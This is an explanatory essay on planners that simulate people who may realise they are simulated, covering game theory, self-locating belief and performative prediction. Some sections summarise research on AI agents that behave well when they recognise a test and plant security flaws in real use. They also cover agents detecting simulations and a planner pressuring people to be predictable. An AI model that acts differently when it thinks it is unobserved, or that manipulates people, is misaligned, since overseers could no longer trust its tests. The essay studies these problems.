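# How planning agents should treat simulated humans who react to being simulated

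## What goes wrong when a planner simulates a person who is thinking about the planner?

A planner is an agent that chooses an action by predicting and comparing the results of several options, as a delivery robot might when choosing between two corridors. When the results depend on people, the planner must also predict what those people will do, and a powerful enough planner could do this by simulating them in detail. But people make predictions too, including about the planner, so a simulated person may reason about the machine running the simulation and may even conclude that he exists only inside it. It is then unclear how far the planner can rely on what the simulated person does.

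AI safety researcher Koen Holtman illustrated the problem in a 2019 short story. Dave asks his robot butler, PAL, for a cup of coffee. PAL can take a short route, A, or a longer route, B, to the coffee machine. It simulates both and scores the outcomes. The simulations include Dave because PAL has to avoid running into him, and a recent improvement lets PAL simulate him much better than before.

When PAL simulates taking route B, the simulated Dave is puzzled to see it set off the long way round. Then he remembers that no PAL computer has ever made a mistake. A real PAL would have taken route A, so he concludes that he must be a simulation, running inside PAL while it works out the value of route B. Holtman calls this a simulation epiphany. The simulated Dave is delighted to know his creator and his creator's goals, so he picks PAL up and runs with it to the coffee machine. This makes route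 B the fastest in PAL's simulations, so PAL takes it. The real Dave then sees his robot going the wrong way and wonders what has made it stupid, or perhaps he has the same epiphany. Holtman leaves open how the real Dave reacts, and much of the difficulty lies in that question.

### The basic terms

PAL's world model is the part that predicts what happens next, including what Dave does. Holtman (2021), in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, explains the idea with a game of dice. The model contains a green die, a red die and their sum, and a simulator generates new values for all three each time it runs. The probability of a 12 is the probability that the next run produces a sum of 12, which is 1 in 36. PAL's run of route B is a rollout, meaning one simulated run of the future that starts from a candidate action. The Dave inside that rollout is the copy, and the Dave who wants the coffee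 is the original.

In game theory, a best response is the action that does best for an agent, given what the others do. If Dave always keeps to one side of the hallway, PAL's best response is to pass on the other. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, possibly randomised, each of which is a best response to the others. In matching pennies, two players each show a coin, and one wins if the coins match while the other wins if they differ. A player who always shows heads loses to anyone who has noticed. In the only equilibrium, both players choose heads or tails with equal probability.

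A fixed point is a prediction that remains correct after everyone has reacted to it, such as a forecast of a bank run that sends depositors hurrying to the bank. *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games* (Nash, 1950) treats an equilibrium as a kind of fixed point. One combination of strategies "counters" another if each player's strategy in the first does as well as possible against the other players' strategies in the second. An equilibrium is a combination that counters itself. Nash used Kakutani's fixed-point theorem to prove that at least one equilibrium exists whenever each player has finitely many options and may randomise over them.

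### Why anyone would simulate people

Holtman has PAL simulate Dave to avoid colliding with him, and real robots have the same reason to simulate people. The simplest planners assume that a pedestrian will keep moving at constant velocity. Others, which *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) lists as "interaction-aware", also model how people react to the robot's plan. Hu, Gong and colleagues (2026) built a robot controller of this kind in *NavThinker*. Their robot can move forward, turn left, turn right or stop. Before each step, the world model predicts the next scene for each move, and the controller uses all four predictions to choose one. During training, the penalties for getting in people's way used forecasts of where they would walk.

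In the simulated buildings used for training, the robot reached its goal in 59.5% of attempts, compared with 56.3% for the best earlier method, and its rate of collisions with people fell from 41.2% to 39.1%. In buildings new to the robot, it collided less than the earlier method but also reached its goal less often. Dave would find it hard to keep believing that PAL never errs if PAL failed as often as this robot. The pedestrians in this world model are also far simpler than the copy of Dave, because they have future positions but no opinions about the robot.

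A planner may also simulate people to help them. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant for the block-building game Minecraft that has to work out which of more than 10^400 possible houses its partner wants. It searches over future sequences of moves, using a neural network to predict what the human will do next. A simulated builder working alone needed about 200 placing and breaking actions and finished 71% of the house. With the assistant, the same builder needed 158 and the pair finished 80%. The assistant also reduced the number of actions that real players took. Laidlaw and colleagues warn that an assistant with a poor model of how people communicate could do badly with real people, which is a reason for a planner to make its model of the person as faithful as possible.

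Laidlaw and colleagues, however, define a best response as the assistant policy that maximises the expected total of the shared reward, given a fixed human policy. That human policy depends only on the state of the game and the goal, not on what the assistant has done before, so the simulated builder cannot form a view of what the assistant is trying to do. They made this choice for simplicity, and note that a human policy could in general depend on the history.

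Negotiators have more reason to form such views. In *Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had language models haggle over a price in repeated rounds, each side keeping its own budget or cost private. The planner drafts several possible moves, simulates how each would play out against a second language model that has read the earlier rounds, and picks the one with the best outcome. Liu and colleagues proved that no single policy does best against every opponent in these games, so a negotiator gains from modelling the particular opponent it faces. The opponents in the study were also language models, but an accurate simulation of a shrewd human buyer would have to include the buyer's guesses about the seller, which raises the same problem as in Dave's house.

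### Regress, contradiction and mismatch

Three separate faults can spoil a rollout like PAL's, and discussions of the story tend to slide from one to another.

The regress arises because PAL models Dave, who models PAL, which models Dave, and so on. The survey *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (2017) describes this as possibly infinite reasoning of the form "I believe that you believe that I believe...". Computing it literally quickly becomes unmanageable. If PAL compares two routes, and each rollout contains a complete PAL that compares two routes, there are 1,024 rollouts at the tenth level, and none of them can finish without an eleventh. A real machine has to stop at some level and assume something about the other agent there. The survey notes that recursive methods assume each agent takes its own beliefs to be deeper than the other's, which cannot be true of both agents. *Embedded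 Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar flaw in learning algorithms that estimate how an agent's actions will shape what another agent learns. These algorithms often assume that the other agent is not making the same kind of estimate. The paper calls consistent mutual prediction a central problem for agents that learn by predicting one another.

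A regress can be harmless. Two people approach each other on a path where everybody keeps right. Each can reason about the other's reasoning to any number of levels, and at every level they will conclude that they should keep right.

The simulation can run into a contradiction, where each further level of reasoning about the other's reasoning changes the prediction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* compares kicking a rock down a hill with kicking a person down it. The rock's weight and the slope determine what happens to it, but the person will try to anticipate the kick. The entry then describes a fugitive who must cross a river by one of three bridges. The first is safe, the second carries a 10% chance of death from falling rocks, and the third a 20% chance of death from cobras. If nobody were chasing him, he would simply take the safe bridge. But an armed pursuer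 can wait at one of the bridges. She will expect him at the safe one, so he should risk the rocks. She can follow that reasoning too, so perhaps he should risk the cobras, but she can also anticipate that. Whenever she makes a definite prediction and he knows what it is, he has a reason to choose a different bridge.

Both can escape this loop by randomising. If the pursuer only wants the fugitive dead and doesn't care how, in equilibrium she guards the safe bridge about 40% of the time, the rocks 34% and the cobras 26%. He chooses them roughly 30%, 33% and 37% of the time, and survives about six times in ten. Neither would gain by changing their own probabilities, even if they knew the other's. So a fixed point does exist here, but it has to be a prediction of probabilities rather than of a particular bridge.

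PAL and Dave can have the same problem even though neither wishes the other harm. Suppose that Dave knows how PAL chooses routes, that he carries PAL only when he is sure of being the copy, and that copy and original reason alike. If PAL predicts that Dave will carry it on route B, it takes route B in reality. Dave then can't be sure he is the copy when he sees PAL on route B, so he leaves PAL alone. If PAL predicts that Dave will leave it alone, it always takes route A in reality. Only a copy then ever sees PAL on route B, so he can be sure he is the copy, and he carries PAL. Write d for the reaction that PAL predicts, p(d) for the plan PAL then adopts, and r(p) for what Dave does on seeing route B if he knows the plan is p. A correct prediction must be a fixed point, r(p(d)) = d, but neither "carry" nor "leave alone" is one. The copy in Holtman's story infers that he is simulated because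 taking route B would be a mistake, but he overlooks that carrying PAL makes route B the right choice.

The mismatch is a simpler problem, in which the copy reacts to evidence that the original will not have. In Holtman's variation on the story, the copy sees PAL on the ordinary route A and then notices that his world has only five colours and consists of polygons. What he does next tells PAL little about the original, who will never see such a thing. The copy need not model PAL's reasoning, so no regress arises and PAL gets a definite prediction, but the prediction is about somebody in a different situation.

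One reader objected to Holtman that a simulator this crude would probably model Dave's mind too crudely for him to notice the polygons. That holds if the simulator models minds and scenery in equal detail. But to predict Dave's decisions, a planner might well model his decision-making in more detail than the scenery.

In the original story, the copy and the original person both see PAL on route B, provided that PAL goes through with it. The rollout then ends, while the original person finds himself still standing by the coffee machine. The reader who objected to the polygons also pointed out that, for this reason, the trick might work only once, and Holtman accepted that any risk analysis has to cover longer stretches of interaction. More computing power would remove the polygons, but it would not resolve a contradiction.

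### Perfect and imperfect predictors

Holtman found the puzzle while working on AI designs with provable safety properties, and he published the story mainly to ask whether anyone had solved it. He offered several incompatible morals, with remedies ranging from penalising epiphanies to erasing some of the copy's knowledge. He concluded from the replies that nobody had solved the puzzle and that it was best to treat it as two problems.

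In the limiting case where PAL predicts Dave perfectly, the real Dave will by definition have an epiphany if the simulated Dave does. The remaining problem is one of game theory. If the user manual has taught Dave to suspect that a PAL on route B is trying to trick him into an epiphany, a PAL that foresees this suspicion will not attempt the trick. But if Dave comes to rely on that, the trick works again. Holtman likens the exchange to *The Princess Bride*, in which a man tries to deduce which of two cups holds poison by working out how his opponent would expect him to reason.

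The other problem arises when an imperfect predictor replaces the perfect one that a design assumes. Holtman saw no general answer and proposed to go case by case. In one case, PAL takes route B, expecting a lift, but Dave just stares. PAL could correct this prediction error by changing either its world model or the world. Holtman's later paper on counterfactual planning distinguishes between a model used as a theory of a game and one used as its rules. If somebody throws two ones and writes down a score of 12, the throw refutes the model if it is a theory, but if it is the rules, the player has made a mistake. An agent instructed only to reduce prediction error has no reason to prefer changing the model over changing the world. In the darkest reading of the story, PAL sets out to persuade everyone that they live in a simulation, because people who already believe it have fewer epiphanies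 and so are easier to predict. *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function* (Holtman, 2020) describes a milder incentive of this sort, in which an agent that loses reward for uncertainty about its results gains a reason to pressure the people around it into being more predictable. Holtman observes that road engineers do this to drivers, but an agent might push so hard that it threatens human freedom or dignity.

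In Holtman's other case, PAL wrongly predicts that the epiphany will lead Dave to attack it. Route B now looks terrible, so PAL never takes it and never finds out that the prediction was wrong. When a planner overrates an action, it tries the action and can discover the mistake, but it may underrate an action indefinitely because it never tries it. Liu and colleagues deliberately bias their negotiating system towards overrating actions by telling the model that plays the opponent to favour the planner whenever the real opponent's response is uncertain. Holtman suggested that PAL should occasionally try an action that looks inferior. He added that if the manual mentioned this habit, Dave would also be less likely to think he was simulated, since PAL might be taking route B only as an experiment.

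## Can a simulated person work out that they are simulated, and what would they do about it?

In Holtman's story of *the simulation epiphany problem*, the copy of Dave sees PAL on route B and takes this as proof that he is in a simulation. One reader replied that it doesn't prove this, because the original Dave sees PAL there too whenever the simulation favours route B.

This reply holds only if the real PAL ends up on route B. If the real PAL always takes route A, only copies ever see it on route B, so Holtman's copy is right that it is simulated. The reader also assumed a single level of simulation. If the simulated PAL runs simulations of its own, copies outnumber originals, and a person is more likely to be a copy than an original.

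The five colours and the polygons are a different kind of evidence, because they appear only in rollouts. *Can agents whose sole duty is to keep humans alive be hijacked* (2026) reports that some AI agents recognised a simulation from similar defects, equipment readings of zero and clocks that started at zero, and that the researchers corrected both. The strength of the evidence from route B depends instead on how often PAL really takes that route.

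### The coffee example with numbers

Suppose, for example, that PAL simulates each route once and then, in reality, takes route B with probability q. One copy of Dave always sees PAL on route B, and the original sees it there with probability q. If Dave counts copies and originals equally, then when he sees PAL on route B, his credence (degree of belief) that he is the copy is 1/(1+q). This is a self-locating belief, a belief about which of several possible observers he is.

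Suppose also that helping has a value of 1 for Dave if he is the copy, because he enjoys serving his creator, and −3 if he is the original, because PAL is heavy and he looks foolish. Helping is then worthwhile if his credence that he is the copy is above 3/4, which requires q to be below 1/3.

PAL's only objective is to minimize time. Route A takes 60 seconds, and Route B takes 90 seconds if PAL drives it alone or 30 if Dave helps. PAL uses the rollout to work out how likely Dave is to help, then compares the routes' expected times.

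| How often Dave helps | Expected time on route B | How often PAL takes route B | Dave's credence that he is the copy | What Dave then prefers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 90 seconds | Never | 1 | To help |
| Half the time | 60 seconds | One time in three | 3/4 | Neither |
| Always | 30 seconds | Always | 1/2 | To leave PAL alone |

As in the version without figures, "never helps" and "always helps" are both self-defeating, so only the middle row is consistent. In that row, both routes take PAL 60 seconds on average, so it loses no time on average by randomising, and Dave has no reason to prefer helping or not helping.

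One time in three is the frequency at which Dave is willing to keep helping half the time. PAL's own preferences don't determine it. If PAL settled ties by always taking route A, Dave would become certain he was the copy, and the loop would start again. PAL also gains nothing from its more detailed model of Dave, since its coffee still takes 60 seconds on average.

Now suppose PAL runs 100 rollouts of route B and Dave knows this. When he sees PAL take route B, his credence that he is simulated is at least 100/101, even if PAL always takes that route in reality. He therefore always helps in the rollouts, so PAL takes route B, and the real Dave helps too because he has the same evidence. The prediction is correct and nobody has to randomise. The real Dave is mistaken in thinking he is in a rollout, and helping leaves him 3 worse off, while PAL gets its coffee in 30 seconds.

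Four rollouts are enough to do this. With n rollouts the credence is n/(n+q), which is above 3/4 for every q when n is greater than 3. A planner could therefore change how a person behaves just by simulating him more often, if the person knew about it.

So far Dave has treated q as a fact about PAL that his decision cannot change. He might instead decide in advance how often to help, knowing that PAL will simulate his policy and respond to it. With one rollout per route, his best policy is to help slightly less than half the time. PAL then stays on route A, the original loses nothing, and the copy's enjoyment is worth almost 1/2 on average. In the middle row of the table, Dave's gains and losses add up to 0.

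That policy is hard to stick to. If PAL never takes route B in reality, a copy who sees it there can be certain that he is a copy, and would like to help every time. But the policy requires him to hold back about half the time to protect an original who is elsewhere. With 100 rollouts this conflict disappears, because always helping brings 100 gains and one loss, so it is also the best policy to choose in advance. But this total is right only if the enjoyment of 100 copies is worth 100 times that of one.

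The absent-minded driver problem in decision theory shows this tension. A driver wants to take the second exit from a motorway but cannot remember, at any exit, whether he has already passed one. Taking the first exit is worth 0 to him, taking the second is worth 4, and driving past both is worth 1. If he must choose one fixed rule before setting out, he should always drive on, because always leaving would take him off at the first exit. But when he reaches an exit, he may reason that it is equally likely to be the first or the second, so leaving seems to be worth 2. Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) sorted the many responses to this puzzle in *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox*.

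### How to count copies

Philosophers disagree about whether Dave should count copies and originals equally. Their standard case is Sleeping Beauty, who goes to sleep on Sunday. If a fair coin lands heads, experimenters wake her once. If it lands tails, they wake her twice and erase her memory of the first time. When she wakes, how confident should she be that the coin landed heads? "Thirders" answer 1/3, because only one of the three possible awakenings follows heads. "Halfers" answer 1/2, because she always knew that she would wake up and has learned nothing about the coin. The dispute remains unsettled, as Conitzer notes in *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?*

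The thirder's answer is 1/(1+q). A halfer would argue that seeing PAL on route B should not change the probability q that PAL really takes that route, because somebody sees PAL there whatever PAL does in reality. If PAL really takes route B, Dave is equally likely to be the copy or the original. On this view, his credence that he is the copy is 1 − q/2, and he should help as long as q is below 1/2. In the consistent state, PAL would then take route B half the time.

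Conitzer examines whether the matter can be settled by turning the puzzle into a decision and seeing which belief leads to sensible actions. But actions also depend on a decision rule. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2023) describes two competing combinations of belief and decision rule. One pairs a thirder's beliefs with causal decision theory, which evaluates an action only by its effects. The other pairs a halfer's beliefs with evidential decision theory, which also treats the choice as evidence of what others in the same position will choose.

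A halfer Dave who reasons evidentially would assume that if he helps, everybody in his position helps. With probability 1 − q, the copy is the only one there and the total is 1. With probability q, both the copy and the original help and the total is −2. Helping is therefore worth 1 − 3q, which is positive when q is below 1/3. A thirder who reasons causally has the same threshold, despite assigning a different probability to being the copy. The threshold is 1/2 for a halfer who reasons causally and 1/5 for a thirder who reasons evidentially. The choice of method can therefore change what Dave does, although having several rollouts can make it matter less.

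### Simulating a player who cannot tell

Game theorists have studied what happens when one player can pay to simulate another. In the main example in *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023), Alice has $100,000 in savings and is considering an AI assistant from a company called Bobble. If the assistant cooperates, it earns $50,000, which she and Bobble share equally. But Bobble may have told it to fake a malfunction and steal all $150,000. Alice expects this, so she decides not to use the assistant.

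Suppose that Alice can pay a programmer $7,000 to run the assistant, Bobble, in a sandbox and find out what it will do. This does not produce perfect trust, because if Bobble always cooperated, Alice would save the fee by trusting it without checking, and Bobble would then be tempted to steal. In equilibrium, Bobble defects 7% of the time, and Alice simulates it with probability 5/6 and otherwise trusts it.

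At these rates, neither side can do better by changing its strategy. Simulating spares Alice a 7% risk of losing $100,000, which is worth exactly the fee. Bobble earns $25,000 by cooperating and the same on average by defecting, which gives a one-in-six chance of $150,000. Compared with walking away, Alice is better off by $16,250 on average and Bobble by $25,000. The old equilibrium, in which Alice walks away without simulating, also remains.

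When the fee for simulating Bobble falls, Bobble defects less often, but Alice does not simulate more. She has to simulate just often enough to keep Bobble indifferent between cooperating and defecting, and his temptation to defect does not depend on her fee. Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer proved that a low enough fee creates an equilibrium that is better for both players whenever a lack of trust in the simulated player is the only obstacle to cooperation.

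Simulation has worse results in other games. If one player's gain is the other's loss, simulation can help only the simulator. It can also harm the simulator, even when it is free and voluntary, because the other player can commit to an action knowing that the simulator will see it and adapt.

In an example about a start-up, one partner's ability to simulate the other leaves both worse off. The two could earn 100 each, and one of them would keep the money in an account with a four-letter password. The other could double her own earnings by guessing it, but there are 456,976 possibilities and a wrong guess would send her to jail, so she doesn't try. If she can easily simulate her partner choosing the password, she will steal the money. Her partner foresees this and refuses to start the company. Dave could similarly worry about a robot that simulates him in enough detail to learn the code for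 his burglar alarm.

All of these results depend on the assumption that the simulated player either never learns it is in a simulation or cannot react if it does, so they do not cover Dave's epiphany. Kovařík and colleagues list this assumption as a limitation of their approach, and expect it to become harder to satisfy as situations grow more complicated and AI agents more capable.

They also assumed that a simulation reveals the exact action the other player will take, including the outcome of any coin it tosses. But in the consistent state of the coffee example, PAL learns only that Dave helps half the time. In *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024), Alice, too, can learn only the probabilities. She gains $20,000 if Bob's robot cooperates and loses $100,000 if it steals, so she will trust any robot that cooperates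 at least 5/6 of the time. She has already paid for the simulation when she makes this choice, so the fee doesn't change the threshold, and Bob has no reason to offer a robot that cooperates more often. But with such a robot she only breaks even on average, before counting the fee. She therefore has no reason to simulate it, and no deal is made.

Simulation becomes useful again if Alice can also trust the robot partially, for example by using a safer bank that lowers the profit and the amount at risk. The robot has to cooperate about 88% of the time to keep her full trust after a simulation, which leaves her enough to cover a small fee.

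### When the player can sometimes tell

Kovařík later dropped the assumption that the player cannot tell whether it is being simulated. In *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025), Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues imagine a company that puts an AI coding assistant through 1,000 tests and, if it passes them all, uses it 10,000 times. The assistant may secretly want to plant security flaws, and it cares only about what happens in real use.

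If the assistant can always recognise a test, it behaves well in every test and plants flaws afterwards, so the company learns nothing about its intentions. If it can never recognise one, it has to plant flaws at the same rate in tests and in real use. Its best rate is then about one in a thousand, provided that it values honest work no more than being rejected. At that rate, it has a 37% chance of passing all the tests, and if it passes, it plants about ten flaws in real use. Tests that assistants can't recognise therefore catch many bad ones and limit how many flaws the rest plant.

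In the intermediate case, the assistant sometimes notices a clue that could appear only in a test, or only in real use. It remembers nothing from one task to the next. If real use usually contains such a clue, an assistant that sees none will infer that it is probably in a test. It can then behave well until it is certain that it is in real use, so extra tests don't help. If tests usually contain a clue instead, an assistant that sees none will infer that it is probably in real use, and may misbehave. The company can then catch it in a test that contained no clue.

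Dave's polygons are a clue that appears only in simulations, so an ordinary-looking hallway is some evidence that he is real. In the coffee example, suppose that PAL runs one rollout of each route and that the simulation shows visible polygons 60% of the time. A copy who notices them is certain that he is simulated, and helps. PAL therefore predicts help at least 60% of the time and expects route B to take no more than 54 seconds, so it always goes that way. The original Dave sees PAL on route B and no polygons. His credence that he is a copy is 0.4/1.4, or about 29%, and he does not help, so route B takes 90 seconds every time. PAL's plan is stable, unlike in the first version of the example, but it rests on a wrong prediction that more thinking by Dave would not correct.

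*Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation* (Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen, 2024) examines the benefits of keeping a simulated agent uncertain. In the paper, someone tests an AI system without letting it know whether the task is real. This can screen out a system with the wrong goals and discipline one that gets through.

*Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) turns problems of this kind into benchmarks for algorithms. In a simple example, an agent in reality gets 10 for doing what it wants and 1 for doing what its tester wants. The tester runs a first simulation with probability 4/5 and rejects the agent if it misbehaves. Suppose that if the agent passes, the tester runs a second simulation with the same probability.

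An agent that always misbehaves then earns 2 on average, because it reaches reality only one time in five. An agent that always behaves earns 1. The best policy is to behave about 55% of the time, which earns about 2.4. But an agent that plans to always misbehave would not discover this by considering one action at a time. A single good action might get it past one simulation, but it would expect to fail the next, and in reality the good action would earn it 9 less than misbehaving. Like Dave and the absent-minded driver, the agent can do better by choosing a policy for all the situations it cannot tell apart.

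### Simulations inside simulations

Uncertainty about whether they are simulated can also help agents cooperate. *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) considers two AI agents in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Before they act, a device simulates the two of them in the same situation and shows them the result.

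A single simulation does not help. The simulated agents have no device, so any agent that has watched a simulation knows that it is itself real. Its action can no longer influence the other agent's action, so it defects. The simulated agents therefore need a device of their own, as do the agents inside their simulation, and so on.

To prevent an infinite regress, the device refuses each request with a small probability, say 1%. The procedure can then call itself:

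1. With probability 1%, start with an empty record. Otherwise, run this whole procedure one level down and take the record that it returns.
2. Show the record to both agents and ask each for an action.
3. Add the two actions to the record and pass it up.

Only actions taken in reality, the top level, earn anything. The procedure is certain to end eventually, after 99 simulations on average. An agent that sees a record of twelve rounds knows there are twelve levels below it, but it can't tell how many are above.

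This is equivalent to playing the same game repeatedly without knowing when it will end. The first round is the deepest simulation, where the device did not run another, and the last round is reality. If the device runs each requested simulation with probability p, the chance that exactly k simulated rounds come before the real one is p^k(1−p). A player would put the same weights on successive rounds of an endless game if each round counted p times as much as the one before. Any strategy therefore has the same average payoff in both settings, and the established results about repeated games apply here too.

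One such result is that threats can sustain cooperation. Suppose both agents cooperate until they see a defection in the record, and defect from then on. Let mutual cooperation be worth 3 to each agent, mutual defection 1, and defecting against a cooperator 5. An agent that sees no defection in the record has a 1% chance of being real, in which case defecting earns it 5. Otherwise, the agents on every level above will see its defection and defect too, and the real outcome will be worth only 1. Defecting is therefore worth 1.04 on average, against 3 for cooperating. With these payoffs, the agents would still cooperate even if the device refused almost half of all requests.

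The agents in this argument care only about reality, unlike the copy in the coffee example, who enjoys helping for its own sake. They also differ from Dr. Evil in the philosopher Adam Elga's 2004 thought experiment, who has to consider that he may be a duplicate who will be tortured if he does not cooperate. Kovarik and colleagues point out that such a threat has no effect on a simulated agent that doesn't care what happens inside the simulation. Their agents cooperate because somebody one level up may be watching.

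The same equivalence makes extortion possible. According to the "folk theorem" for repeated games, if the future matters enough, almost any achievable outcome can be an equilibrium, as long as each player gets more than the minimum the others could force on it. For example, one agent could demand that its partner cooperate while it defects whenever the number of simulations is divisible by ten, and threaten to defect forever if the partner refuses. Kovarik and colleagues expect that people would hand their decisions to such a device only if they thought they would gain from it. This offers Dave little protection, because he never agreed to let PAL simulate him.

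### The view from the inside

The argument so far takes the view of somebody outside the stack of simulations, but an agent inside it has to decide how likely it is to be real. Kovarik and colleagues show that this question mostly avoids the dispute over the Sleeping Beauty problem. An agent that has seen twelve rounds knows that it is on the only level with exactly twelve below it, so there is nothing to count twice, and thirders and most halfers agree. The probability that there are n levels above the agent is p^n(1−p), which is also the probability that a repeated game will last exactly n more rounds. A minority version of halfing gives a different answer, but it does so for ordinary repeated games as well.

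Dave has no such record. The copy and the original see the same robot in the same hallway, so his decision depends on how he counts.

A known limit on the number of simulations would prevent cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma. An agent that saw the maximum number of simulations would know it was real and defect. Agents one level down would foresee this and defect too, and the same reasoning would apply at every level below them. Computing power is limited, so this matters in practice, although Kovarik and colleagues note that in some other games a fixed number of rounds is enough to improve the outcome.

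They also consider the objection that an agent could always find out whether it was in a simulation. An AI agent knows its surroundings only through a stream of bits, and a simulator can in principle supply the same stream. In practice, the difficulty of doing this depends largely on how closely the agent interacts with the world. Suppose Alice and Bob each give a trusted third party a short program that decides how much to donate to a charity. The programs receive only a list of numbers from earlier simulations, so they can't distinguish the real run from a simulated one. If the programs had to log in to Alice's and Bob's online bank accounts, someone would have to build convincing replicas of the banks.

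Kovarik and colleagues do not extend this argument to people. Someone who believes simulations cannot be conscious might say that the real Dave can tell he is real because he has experiences. This would not help PAL, because a copy that accurately predicts Dave will say the same thing with the same conviction.

### Programs that simulate each other

Agents can achieve something similar without a shared device. In a program game, each player submits a program to act on their behalf, and each program can read the other's code. One option is to submit a program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself, but then two programs that implement the same idea in slightly different code would defect against each other. Another is to submit a program that simulates the other and does whatever it does, but if both programs do this, the simulations never end.

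In 2019, Caspar Oesterheld proposed a remedy called ε-grounded FairBot. With a small probability ε, the program cooperates immediately. Otherwise, it simulates its opponent and copies what the opponent does. When two such programs meet, they simulate each other in a nested chain until one cooperates immediately, and every program up the chain copies that choice. Against an opponent that always defects, the program cooperates only with probability ε. The program has to run its opponent but doesn't have to analyze it, so this approach would work even if the opponent were a large neural network.

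A FairBot never checks whether it is inside a simulation. The players in this game are the people who submit the programs, and nobody simulates them. They are like Dave when he chooses a policy in advance. In recursive joint simulation, however, each simulated agent makes its own choice based on where it thinks it is.

Separate simulations do not work well with three players. If each program simulates both of the others, each simulation starts almost two more on average, so the number of simulations grows without limit. A program could instead simulate one opponent chosen at random, but if it saw that opponent defect, it could not distinguish cheating from punishing the third player for cheating.

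Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, solved this by giving every program the same sequence of random numbers. A program counts the numbers before the first one below ε and treats that count as the number of rounds already played. To simulate an earlier round, it removes numbers from the start of the sequence before passing it on. The simulated programs then behave as though they were in that earlier round, and cannot determine how many rounds follow. The simulations always end, and the program has access to the whole history, so it can identify which programs to punish.

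With shared random numbers, these simulation-based programs can support almost every outcome that the folk theorem allows. Cooper and colleagues proved that without shared random numbers, no simulation-based program can support the full range of outcomes available to programs that compare source code.

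## Is there always a prediction that stays true once people react to it?

Economists were debating this problem decades before Holtman wrote about PAL. In 1928 Oskar Morgenstern argued that economic theory and statistics could not produce valid economic forecasts, because people act on an authoritative forecast and so change the economy it describes. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction performative if it changes the outcome it is about. Some performative predictions make themselves more likely to come true. If a video site expects a visitor to like a video and displays it prominently, the visitor is more likely to click on it. Others make themselves less likely to come true. When a traffic service reports that a road is clear, drivers switch to it and fill it up.

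Three economists answered Morgenstern in 1954 by showing that a forecaster can, in principle, allow for the public's reaction and still publish a correct forecast. Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani showed this for prices, and Herbert Simon showed it for elections, where a forecast may draw voters towards the predicted winner or the underdog.

Let y be the announced forecast, on a scale from 0 to 1, and let R(y) be the outcome once people have reacted to it. The forecast is correct if y = R(y), which makes y a fixed point of R. The theorem guarantees at least one fixed point if R is continuous, meaning that the outcome never jumps when the forecast changes slightly.

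To prove it, consider the gap R(y) − y. When y is 0, the gap cannot be negative, because no outcome is below 0. When y is 1, the gap cannot be positive, because no outcome is above 1. If the gap is continuous, it must therefore equal zero for some y from 0 to 1, and that forecast is correct. Simon made the same argument with a drawing. A line drawn from the left edge of a square to the right edge without lifting the pencil must touch the diagonal. If the forecast consists of several numbers, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem gives the same result.

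Suppose a traffic service forecasts what share of commuters will take a bridge rather than a tunnel. If the forecast is 0%, the share who take the bridge is 90%, and each ten-point increase in the forecast lowers that share by eight points, so R(y) = 0.9 − 0.8y. A forecast of 20% leads 74% of commuters to take the bridge, and a forecast of 80% leads 26% to take it. The only correct forecast is 50%, which leads 50% to take the bridge.

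Grunberg and Modigliani assumed that only public forecasts have such effects. But a belief can change its holder's behaviour without being spoken. LessWrong's *Self Fulfilling/Refuting Prophecies* gives the example of a person who becomes more confident by believing that she is confident. A planner's unspoken predictions can also affect the person they are about. PAL never tells Dave what it expects him to do, but it chooses a route based on that expectation, and Dave sees the route.

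### Reactions that jump

People often act on a forecast only when it crosses a threshold, which makes R discontinuous. For example, school counsellors may give extra attention to students whose predicted probabilities fall below a fixed level (Perdomo, 2025, *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*).

Perdomo also constructs a reaction that makes any single forecast wrong by one percentage point. The event is one point more likely than the forecast if the forecast is 50% or less, and one point less likely if the forecast is above 50%. For example, a forecast of 50% produces a 51% chance, and a forecast of 51% produces a 50% chance.

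Randomising can sometimes close such a gap. In the coffee example, PAL switches abruptly between routes, but a consistent solution exists because the routes tie at the switching point, so PAL can randomise between them. Kakutani's theorem, which Nash used, covers jumps of this kind. In Perdomo's example, nobody is indifferent at 50%, and the chance there is 51%.

### When several forecasts are correct

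The theorem guarantees at least one fixed point, but there may be more. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, imagine a newspaper whose AI forecasts the chance of a run on a bank. Readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money, and the chance of a run becomes

R(y) = y − 1.5(y − 0.1)(y − 0.6)(y − 0.9).

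The forecast is correct whenever one of the brackets is zero, so 10%, 60% and 90% are all correct. The bank's customers would much prefer 10%, but a newspaper that cares only about being right has no reason to choose it.

A correct prediction can also hide a mistake. BMJ's *Why all self-fulfilling prophecies matter* (2021) describes a patient, Chris, whose doctors predict a poor outcome and therefore withdraw life-sustaining treatment. Chris dies, so the prediction comes true whether or not Chris would have recovered well with further treatment. Philosophers of science once thought such predictions raised only minor or easily avoided problems, and they have ignored the topic since the 1970s. Kopec argued in *A More Fulfilling (and Frustrating) Take on Reflexive Predictions* (2011) that they had settled the matter too early.

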